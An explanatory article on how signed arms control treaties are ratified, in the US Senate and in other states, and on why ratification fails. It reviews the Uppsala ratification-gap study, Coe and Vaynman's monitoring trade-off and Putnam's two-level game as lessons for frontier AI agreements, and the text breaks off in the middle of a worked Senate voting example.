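# Domestic ratification of arms control treaties and its lessons for AI agreements

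## How a signed treaty becomes binding

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states accept limits on the weapons they build, test, keep or sell. Diplomats settle the text, and a minister or head of government signs it. Signing formally endorses the treaty, but under most modern treaties it does not yet bind the state to the terms. The state must then ratify the treaty by declaring to the other parties that it is now bound, after obtaining any approval its own law requires. A hostile legislature can therefore block a finished treaty, as the US Senate did in 1999 when it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A new government can also block one by never asking for the vote.

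Some researchers now read this history as a warning for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines Uppsala University's database of 128 arms control agreements. It concludes that domestic politics, rather than treaty design, probably decides whether states ratify the treaties they sign, and that AI agreements face the same problem. Both conclusions are open to argument, and assessing them depends partly on understanding who must approve a treaty, in what order, and by what margin.

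### From agreed text to legal force

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and possessing chemical weapons, went through every stage of the U.S. ratification process, some of them twice.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it in April 1996. A floor vote planned for September fell through, the two-year Congress ended, and the treaty went back to the committee. On 24 April 1997, the full Senate voted 74 to 26 in favour, with 28 conditions attached. Clinton could then ratify the treaty, and the next day the United States deposited its instrument of ratification, the formal document that declares a state's consent, with the UN Secretary-General. Most modern treaties require this last step, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International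 Law and Agreements*. The two sides of a bilateral treaty exchange instruments, while parties to a multilateral treaty submit theirs to a depositary, an office that keeps the official record.

Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty may not be in force. Its drafters decide when it takes effect, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was set to do so 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification. Hungary supplied that ratification in October 1996, which fixed the date at 29 April 1997 whatever the US Senate did. The United States ratified four days before that date. Under other treaties, early ratifiers wait years. The United Kingdom deposited its instrument for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in June 1971, but the convention entered into force only in January 1980, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980).

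The last stage is domestic. Some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning American courts can apply them directly. Others need implementing legislation, an ordinary law that turns the state's promise into duties for firms and individuals. Without that law, Mulligan notes, the provision still binds the United States internationally, but US courts cannot enforce it. Congress did not pass the implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention until October 1998, so for about eighteen months the United States owed other parties declarations and inspections at private chemical plants but had no statute to compel the plants to comply. In Britain, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, before the government ratified the convention in May.

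The president ratifies treaties, although people often say that the Senate does. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which gives its "advice and consent", and the president then ratifies the treaty or declines to. In an account of the treaty power published by the U.S. Senate, Arthur Rynearson calls the Senate's approval a necessary but not sufficient condition. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study prepared for the Senate, covers ratification in its chapter on what the president may do after the vote, alongside resubmission and refusal.

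In international law, "treaty" means any binding agreement between states, but in American usage it means only those that require a two-thirds vote of the Senate. An executive agreement, which a president concludes without that vote, can therefore bind the United States internationally without being a "treaty" in the domestic sense.

### What a signature commits a state to

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This obligation is much weaker than full compliance. A signatory of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, did not have to admit inspectors before it ratified. But if two states signed a treaty freezing their missile forces at current levels, and one doubled its force while its parliament deliberated, it would plausibly breach Article 18, because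 ratification would then freeze forces at levels quite different from those the two had agreed. Lawyers disagree about how much the article forbids in cases between these two.

The duty lasts until the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The convention does not define undue delay.

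The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. American courts and the executive branch generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through consistent practice. Mulligan also cites Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, who told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2016 that this was the executive's opinion and that the Senate did not share it in important respects. The hearing concerned the nuclear test ban treaty, which the United States had signed twenty years earlier but not ratified, so it still mattered what a signature without ratification required.

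"Unsigning" is the informal name for notifying a treaty's depositary that a government that signed the treaty does not intend to join it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, this ends the government's interim duty not to undermine the treaty. In April 2019 President Trump told the National Rifle Association's annual meeting that the United States would pull out of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and the government sent the UN a formal notice in July. The United States could not withdraw from the treaty because it had never joined, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the announcement a withdrawal, as was common at the time. The notice ended the interim duty, but the signature stays on the UN's list, and nothing in the Vienna Convention stops a later president from reversing the notice and asking the Senate for approval.

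### Inside the Senate

The Senate does not have to act on a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty goes first to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can send it to the floor with a favourable report, an unfavourable one or no recommendation. The committee can also take no action, and it has no deadline.

Bills that have not passed die when a Congress ends, but treaties remain before the Senate and only the proceedings on them start over. A treaty still in committee stays there. One that the committee has reported but the full Senate has not finished considering returns to the committee, which must report it again. This happened to the Chemical Weapons Convention at the end of 1996, after elections had changed some of the senators who would vote on it. Because treaties never expire, a labour convention on freedom of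 association that President Truman submitted in 1949 was still pending more than seventy years later.

Once the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader decides whether to bring it up. The leader can do so by unanimous consent or by a motion to take up a specific treaty, which senators cannot debate. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control advocacy group, wrongly tells its readers that unanimous consent is the only way, but it is more accurate when it adds that process often matters more than substance. Senators can debate the treaty and every proposed condition at length. Ending debate against opposition requires cloture, a vote that normally takes sixty senators, and the Senate can then spend up to thirty more hours on the treaty. Supporters who have the two-thirds they need for final approval also have the sixty for cloture, but they may not have the week of floor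 time, which the leader could spend on judges or a budget.

The Senate takes up the treaty's text first and then the resolution of ratification, though it often skips straight to the resolution. Amending the text takes a simple majority and would oblige the president to reopen negotiations, so senators mostly work on the resolution. The additions have names, which the Senate has not always used consistently:

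- A *reservation* changes what the United States owes under the treaty, and the other parties have to accept it.
- An *understanding* records how the United States reads a provision.
- A *declaration* states a position on some matter the treaty raises.
- A *condition* or *proviso* often sets procedural requirements for ratifying the treaty or carrying it out.

Under settled practice, the president can ratify a treaty only by accepting whatever the Senate has attached to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations to its articles, so the Senate attached 28 conditions instead, most of them directed at the president.

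Each of these additions needs only a simple majority, while the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. Fifty-one senators can therefore block a treaty that sixty-seven would have approved, by attaching a reservation that the other side will never accept. A majority can also remove such conditions. The resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention came to the floor with 33 conditions, and before the final vote the Senate struck out five that the administration considered fatal.

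With all 100 senators present, approval takes 67 votes and 34 can block it. The threshold falls with attendance, so if 90 vote, 60 are enough.

### Other governments' rules

International law lets each state decide nearly everything about how it ratifies a treaty. Hathaway (2008) notes in *Treaties' End* that the Vienna Convention requires a state to consent but leaves domestic law to determine how it decides. A state can rarely escape a treaty by showing that it broke its own rules, so its foreign partners can usually take a ratification at face value. Nigeria argued before the International Court of Justice that a declaration signed with Cameroon did not bind it, because its Supreme Military Council had never given the approval that Nigeria's constitution required. The court rejected the argument in 2002 because, although the rule was important, the violation was not obvious enough for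 Cameroon to have noticed.

**Russia** ratifies treaties by passing a law. The State Duma must approve it, then the Federation Council, the upper house, before the president signs. The constitution requires a majority of all members in each chamber, not just those present, so the Duma needs 226 of its 450 deputies and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Russia completed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997, six months after the convention entered into force.

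In **China**, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that acts for the full congress between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify a treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits the treaty, the Standing Committee decides by a majority of its members, and the president ratifies in accordance with the decision. A 1990 law reserves this procedure for political treaties, boundary and extradition treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law and a few other kinds. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and some don't need even that. A treaty would not meet resistance at the vote, because the Communist Party's leadership will have settled the matter beforehand. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the difficulty lies in strategic calculation and in bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military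 and other agencies. This is plausible, but they discuss it in only one sentence and give no example.

The **United Kingdom** does not require Parliament to vote for a treaty. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither house objects. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the minister can explain why it should go ahead, which starts another 21-day period. The Commons can in principle keep objecting indefinitely, but the House of Lords can only make the minister give reasons, so a government with a working majority can ratify by waiting out the period. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, count the UK procedure as a binding approval requirement but admit that it is a borderline case.

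The **European Union** can conclude treaties in its own right. The Commission usually negotiates, and the Council of member governments decides, by qualified majority or unanimously depending on the subject. The European Parliament must consent to several important categories of treaty, but not to agreements that deal exclusively with foreign and security policy. Where an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, each state joins as well, under its own constitution. This can add many vetoes, including some held by regional governments. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada by refusing to let Belgium's federal government sign. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, which means the parties carry it out while ratifications are still coming in. The EU matters less for arms control, because its member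 states belong to treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention individually.

### Whether the American bar is the highest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues call the US Senate's two-thirds rule the highest ratification bar among democracies. In a survey of every national constitution in force in 2007, Hathaway found only five countries besides the United States whose legislatures must approve treaties in general by a supermajority.

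| Country | Lower or only house | Upper house |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No vote | Two-thirds of those present |
| Algeria | Majority | Three-quarters of all members |
| Burundi | Two-thirds of those present | Two-thirds of those present |
| Iraq | Two-thirds of all members | No vote |
| Micronesia | Two-thirds of all members | None exists |
| Philippines | No vote | Two-thirds of all members |

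The claim is wrong as a ranking, because the Philippines and Micronesia are both democracies and both count absent members against the treaty. A Philippine president needs 16 of 24 senators, however many turn up. This makes the two countries' rules stricter than the American one, though the difference is small in practice because American senators rarely miss an important treaty vote. Both countries were also once under American administration, which fits what Cope and colleagues found across 108 countries: legal origins and colonial history explain most of these rules.

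In 124 countries, the legislature approves treaties by the same majority as ordinary laws. Among the major powers, only the United States requires two-thirds. How hard that is to reach depends more on which parties hold the seats than on the fraction. It is much harder when two parties of roughly equal size vote as blocs than when the president's coalition holds most of the seats.

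## How often ratification, rather than negotiation, was where arms control failed

The two-thirds rule can only stop treaties that reach the Senate, and some that got there have failed. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, a book on the American record in the twentieth century, starts from the hypothesis that ratification politics can matter as much as the negotiations before it. Its examples are the Treaty of Versailles and SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. How common such cases are depends on what one counts.

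### The Uppsala data

Andersson Sundén and colleagues measured the ratification gap, meaning the number or share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it. They found the gap concentrated in a handful of their 128 agreements. The Arms Trade Treaty had the largest gap by number, at 33 states. The table gives their percentages for four agreements. The last row, on the nuclear test ban, comes from the signatures and ratifications listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

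| Agreement | Signatories that have not ratified | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | 100% | Never needed ratification |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 28% | Since 2021 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27% | Since 1967 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 25% | Since 2014 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 5% | No |

The Uppsala team acknowledges that some of these figures are out of date. Newer UN counts in its note show that 21 of 95 signatories (22%) had not ratified the prohibition treaty and 25 of 143 (17%) had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty.

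A bigger difficulty is that the size of the gap does not show whether a treaty failed. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has 116 parties, including every major space power, and the signatories that never ratified it have made little difference. The test ban has the smallest gap in the table, but it is the only treaty there that has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The gap counts every signatory that has not ratified equally, whether or not it has a nuclear programme, and leaves out the three states that never signed.

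The team also tested whether the size of the gap was related to the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty (their proxy for how intrusive its verification is), the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. They found no statistically significant relationship. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which the team suggests may be because credible checks build confidence.

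This null result is probably weaker evidence than the team thinks. The number of mechanisms in a treaty is a rough measure of its intrusiveness, since a treaty with annual declarations, a hotline and a consultative commission would score higher than one whose only mechanism was short-notice inspection of missile factories. And if a handful of agreements account for most of the gap, there is little variation for any design feature to explain.

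The database also has a selection problem, since it includes only agreements that negotiators finished. When governments abandon talks because they cannot accept inspections, there is no treaty to record. The recorded agreements have verification terms that their signatories could already accept. Design could therefore determine whether most arms control succeeds and still show no correlation with the ratification gap.

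The data do not support the domestic politics explanation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer, either. They say that a null result on design cannot identify the real cause, and they base their case for domestic politics on earlier literature and individual examples. The American examples are the Senate's rejection of the test ban, President Trump's "unsigning" of the Arms Trade Treaty and his exit from the Iran deal. A legislature voted a treaty down only in the test ban case. The team also argues that a long wait between signature and ratification is dangerous because a new government may take office in the meantime. That is plausible, but they report no test of it.

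### What makes states ratify

Brender (2018), in *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification*, used data on 186 countries from 1975 to 2010 to study which ones ratify arms control treaties. She modelled both the number of treaties a country had ratified and its decision on individual treaties. She theorised that countries ratify to signal that they want to avoid arms races and wars, and that fast-growing countries have a special reason to do so because declining powers might otherwise attack them before they grow stronger. She also expected democracies to ratify more often, since they tend to support the humanitarian norms behind these treaties.

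Brender's results fit the theory and also suggest that states ratify more often when compliance is less of a burden. This qualifies the Uppsala finding, because that burden depends partly on the treaty's terms, and none of the Uppsala tests measures it. A long list of ratifications may therefore show only that a treaty requires little of its parties.

Other research suggests that threats from abroad can weaken states' support for arms control. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* analysed how long states took to ratify three treaties on such weapons. Democracies and countries in regions with high ratification rates were more likely to ratify, while an insecure environment impeded or delayed ratification. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, smaller states support arms control less when they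 have a major power as a rival. Rivalry had no substantial effect among major powers, apparently because it increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of arms control.

The evidence on domestic institutions is mixed. Gutmann and Kiesow Cortez studied how often democracies concluded international agreements between 1975 and 2010. Those with majoritarian electoral systems concluded fewer than other democracies, but the number of domestic veto players (actors whose consent a policy needs) made no discernible difference. The study does not isolate arms control, and averages over so many countries are a poor guide to what the United States, Russia or China would do, the three countries on which a strategic weapons treaty mostly depends.

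### The American count

*Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf 2015) comes closer to answering the question for the United States. Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, counted around 20 arms control agreements signed by the country in the previous 60 years that affected its weapons programmes or military activities. The Senate voted down one, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. On three other occasions, it did not vote on a treaty that it would probably have rejected at the time. These treaties were SALT II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons.

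The Senate eventually approved two of the four. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. On the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure the size of Soviet explosions and called for on-site monitoring. Both governments pledged to observe the limit anyway, resumed negotiations in 1987 and signed new verification protocols in 1990, after which the Senate gave its consent. Woolf puts the delay at nearly 15 years. So about a fifth of the agreements ran into serious trouble in the Senate, and about a tenth never won its approval.

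Woolf's count covers only one way ratification can fail. It leaves out START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate approved but that never entered into force, and treaties left pending in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States signed protocols to the African and South Pacific nuclear-weapon-free zones in 1996 and to the Central Asian zone in 2014. A nuclear power that joins such a protocol promises, among other things, not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. President Obama submitted the three protocols to the Senate in 2011 and 2015, and the Senate has not approved any of them. Britain, China, France and Russia have all ratified the African and South Pacific protocols.

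Counting these protocols, START II and the Arms Trade Treaty raises the number of signed agreements that never bound the United States from two to seven. But a definition that broad would also include agreements the Senate approved with little trouble, so the overall failure rate might not change much. One such agreement is the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism. The Senate approved it in 2008, but the United States could not ratify it until Congress passed implementing legislation in 2015. The House had passed a version of that legislation in each of the two previous Congresses, but the Senate had not acted on either.

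No count of signed treaties can include those that presidents declined to sign, or negotiators watered down, because they expected the Senate to object.

During the 2015 debate over the Iran deal, its opponents cited much larger numbers. One analyst had counted 22 treaties in American history that Congress rejected by vote and 108 more that it blocked by refusing to vote. On this reading, rejection was routine, and Congress could safely send the negotiators back for better terms. Woolf replied that many of those treaties covered economic and commercial matters with partners seeking a cooperative relationship. Far fewer limited existing weapons or military activities among potential adversaries.

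The difference matters because a country whose commercial treaty fails usually still wants to trade and so has a reason to return to negotiations, while an adversary whose arms treaty fails can go on building weapons. The United States reopened negotiations to satisfy the Senate in only one of Woolf's four cases, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

### Failures by stage

The table sorts prominent failures since the 1970s by how far each agreement got.

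| Stage reached | Agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Never negotiated | US–Chinese nuclear limits | The two governments met in November 2023, but China showed no interest in the US proposals and refused a follow-up |
| Never negotiated | Treaty on weapons in space | Russia and China presented a draft in 2008; the United States prefers non-binding norms |
| Talks stalled or collapsed | Fissile material treaty | The negotiating body agreed on a mandate in 1995, but Pakistan has blocked substantive talks |
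| Talks stalled or collapsed | Verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | The United States rejected the draft in 2001 |
| Talks stalled or collapsed | START III | Russia and the United States never got beyond preliminary talks |
| Signed, never in force | SALT II (1979) | President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration |
| Signed, never in force | START II (1993) | Both legislatures approved it, on different terms |
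| Signed, never in force | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing |
| Signed, never in force | Adapted treaty on conventional forces in Europe (1999) | NATO members withheld ratification over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova |
| In force, then ended or abandoned | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
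| In force, then ended or abandoned | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| In force, then ended or abandoned | Open Skies Treaty (1992) | The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| In force, then ended or abandoned | New START (2010) | Russia suspended participation in 2023; the treaty expired in February 2026 |

Ratification was the sticking point for four of these thirteen. That is not a failure rate, because the list is a selection and nobody can count the treaties that governments never tried to write. Ratification looks like a significant obstacle when considering only signed treaties, but a much smaller one when considering all the weapons that states might have agreed to limit.

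The stage at which an agreement failed can also be a poor guide to the cause. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1997 to begin negotiating START III once START II was in force, but START II never entered into force. START III therefore counts as a failed negotiation, although the underlying problem was the ratification of START II. The adapted treaty on European forces failed at ratification, but NATO governments withheld ratification because of a dispute with Russia, and resistance in their parliaments had little to do with it.

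Governments have disagreed for decades over a fissile material treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, without agreeing on a text to ratify. The talks belong to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so one member can stop them. Pakistan wants the treaty to reduce existing stocks as well as ban new production, and the Congressional Research Service links this partly to its concern about parity with India. The United States strongly objects to including stocks. The George W. Bush administration concluded that a ban was inherently unverifiable and in 2006 proposed a draft without verification measures, but the Obama administration went back to supporting a verified ban.

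### Treaties abandoned after ratification

Ratification does not guarantee that a treaty will last. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, well above the two-thirds majority that treaties need. For thirty years the treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from building nationwide missile defences. In December 2001 President George W. Bush, who wanted such defences, gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the United States left in June 2002 without a Senate vote. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court declined to decide the dispute, and presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own authority.

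The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended because of a dispute over Russia's compliance. The United States spent years trying to persuade Russia to return to the treaty's terms before the Trump administration withdrew in August 2019. In 2020 the administration also left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, after questioning whether it served American interests.

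New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents agreed to in 2021 without another Senate vote. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it was suspending participation. It said it would keep to the numerical limits but would no longer take part in inspections, data notifications or consultative meetings. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for one, and then withheld its own data update. The United States proposed talks on a successor in September 2023, and Russia declined that December.

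All four treaties bound both the United States and Russia until one side withdrew or the treaty expired. START II and the adapted European treaty, by contrast, never took effect because ratification failed. Domestic politics still mattered for the four, since changes of government in Washington clearly contributed to the ABM and Open Skies withdrawals, but no legislature refused to approve any of them.

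Legislatures have also had fewer new treaties to consider. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used the same Uppsala database and counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They think verification depends on both sides trusting each other while feeling highly vulnerable, and that those conditions have disappeared. They also found nearly 40% of all the agreements have no oversight.

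### The monitoring problem

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle arises well before ratification: inspectors who check compliance also learn other things, some of which would help their own state win a war. They use this to explain why the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, when rival states could in principle agree on whatever settlement their arms would have won them and save the money. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that intends to comply could let inspectors see everything.

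In a model with two states, state B may build a new weapon, and state A wants to stop it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes an action that uses up resources, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building arms of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in the weapon. If B gets the weapon, A will have to make more generous offers from then on. Without an agreement, B therefore invests, and A either puts up with it or responds. Both outcomes waste resources that the two could have shared.

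Under an agreement, A makes B a better offer in return for restraint and withdraws it if it catches B cheating. When A relies only on its own intelligence, this works if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Investing costs *k* and produces the weapon with probability λ. *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B, and δ discounts the future. On the left, *S* is the surplus that the two sides gain by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most that A can offer B and later take away. B loses this surplus if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ.

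The condition sets a minimum for τ, which is higher when B can build the weapon quickly or when the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. If spies and satellites alone can raise τ to that minimum, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspections. Otherwise, B has to open itself to monitoring.

In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, B could always accept enough monitoring to make a deal work, however strong its temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not leave A militarily weaker.

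Openness becomes a problem when it also improves A's chances in a conflict. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Past some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. B foresees this and will not open up that far. An agreement is therefore possible only if B can safely allow enough monitoring to reassure A. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm.

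The severity of this trade-off depends on the weapon and on what is near it. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and their production is slow and hard to disguise. Turning fissile material into a bomb takes less space and time, and could happen at any of many military bases. A ban on producing the material is therefore easier to monitor safely than a ban on making weapons from it. Inspections are also less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities than for one whose army runs the sites and whose government is secretive.

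#### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on cases from different periods, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which many in Washington took as proof that it was hiding weapons. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life and his regime. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and guarding him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. The United States never got enough access to be satisfied,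 and it invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one before long, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies or air forces would have required inspectors, because conscription let armies expand quickly and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspections could work. Britain nonetheless refused to be inspected, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

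A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos without anyone's cooperation.

The INF negotiations covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could lose track of. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States made a treaty possible by asking for access to only one missile factory and proposing a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the plant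 without revealing the design of permitted ones.

#### How far the argument reaches

The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Because the trade-off was severe at times in each of them, Coe and Vaynman infer that it probably explains a large part of the world's failures to control arms. That share shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Iraq is an odd test of why states don't agree to treaties, because the UN Security Council imposed disarmament on it after a war. The interwar and INF cases are stronger evidence, because in each the same governments reached agreements where monitoring was safe and failed to reach them where it was not.

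Even in the INF case, Soviet domestic politics affected how severe the trade-off seemed. Soviet leaders dropped their objections after deciding that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The people in Moscow who judged the risk of an inspection may have changed more than the physical risk itself.

The theory can account for the Uppsala result. If states sign only when monitoring is both sufficient and safe, verification terms will explain little about which signed treaties are ratified. The theory also fits the large share of agreements with no oversight, since governments can often agree on limits they can check from outside. However, some of those agreements may have no oversight simply because they require very little.

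Coe and Vaynman go further, saying that the domestic politics of arms control is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. In their view, each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks, who then oppose the agreement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty fits this account well. Senators held it up over weak monitoring and approved it once the Soviet Union accepted better monitoring, so the failure that Woolf attributes to the Senate began with a monitoring problem the negotiators had not solved.

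Agreements can also face opposition or stall in the Senate when they bring no inspections to the United States. The Arms Trade Treaty requires reports on weapons sales but no inspections, yet American opponents attacked it as a threat to gun rights. The Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone protocol does not expose any American base to inspectors, and Obama told the Senate that it would require no change in American law, policy or practice. It has been pending in the Senate since 2015.

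## Why approval at home can be harder than agreement abroad

A treaty that brings no inspectors to the United States can still stall in the Senate, and monitoring problems cannot explain why. The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives a more general account of how domestic politics limits what governments can agree abroad. It describes diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. The leader may lose office by making a concession that makes sense abroad, or end the talks by taking a position that pleases voters.

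### What both sides can accept

A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain approval at home. Two governments can conclude an agreement only if it lies in both win-sets, so smaller win-sets make failure more likely. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements about the islands, but domestic politics in one country or the other blocked them.

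Legislators weigh a treaty against having none, because changing the text would mean reopening the talks. A legislator who thinks failure would do little harm will accept few deals. Putnam therefore expected the United States to make fewer agreements than smaller, more open countries, since most Americans lose little when one fails. His argument is more convincing for trade than for nuclear weapons, because economic self-sufficiency does not protect a country from an arms race. A senator who thinks the United States would win such a race has little reason to accept limits, while one who fears the race may accept quite weak terms.

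Approval can depend on institutions other than the legislature. In Japan in 1930, the prevailing interpretation of the constitution gave the military a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

A government negotiating an arms treaty also tends to find few allies in the other country. In economic negotiations, some groups in each country want what the other side is demanding. German trade unions, for example, might welcome foreign pressure on Germany to spend more. But hardly anyone complains that an arms treaty cuts the adversary's forces too deeply. People at home mostly disagree about how much risk of deadlock to accept for better terms, and the hawks make the win-set smaller. Putnam suggests the SALT talks as an example. He allows for exceptions, such as a treaty that trades limits on sea-based weapons for limits on airborne ones, because people who care about different weapons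 would disagree about the bargain.

### Promises a government cannot keep

Much of the theory of international cooperation is about cheating, in which a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. In *involuntary defection*, a government wants to keep its promise but cannot get approval at home. For example, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress never approved the change.

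Concern for reputation can discourage a government from cheating, but it does not give a president the votes to ratify a treaty. Foreign governments therefore have to judge both whether he means what he promises and whether he can get it approved. If they doubt that he has the votes, they will value the promise less and ask for more in return, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their doubts. A president who has changed his mind can also blame the legislature, so outsiders cannot always tell whether he was unwilling or unable to keep his promise.

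### The sixty-seventh vote

The two-thirds rule makes the American win-set smaller than a simple majority would. How much smaller depends on where the votes are.

Suppose the Senate is split 53 to 47, every senator votes, and all 47 members of the smaller party support a treaty. To reach the 67 votes needed for approval, supporters would need 20 of the 53 senators in the other party, or 38%. They would need only 4 if approval took 51 votes, and 13 to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate. If the larger party were the united one, it would have a simple majority on its own but would still need 14 of the other party's 47 senators to approve the treaty.

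A head count does not show how hard the twentieth senator is to persuade. Suppose the senators are placed on a line from left to right, with higher numbers further right, and each votes for the treaty if it is closer to his or her own position than the outcome without a treaty is. If the treaty is at 5 and the outcome without one is at 12, every senator to the left of the halfway point, 8.5, votes yes. The 47 supporters are all at 6 or below, and the 53 senators in the other party are spaced one-tenth of a point apart, from 6.1 to 11.3.

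The *pivotal senator* is the one whose vote, counting from the left, completes the required majority. Under a two-thirds rule, that is the twentieth senator in the larger party, who stands at 8.0 and votes yes. The treaty passes with 71 votes.

Now suppose the parties polarise, and every senator in the larger party moves one point to the right. The same treaty gets 61 votes, easily enough for a simple majority, but the pivotal senator under the two-thirds rule is now at 9.0 and votes no.

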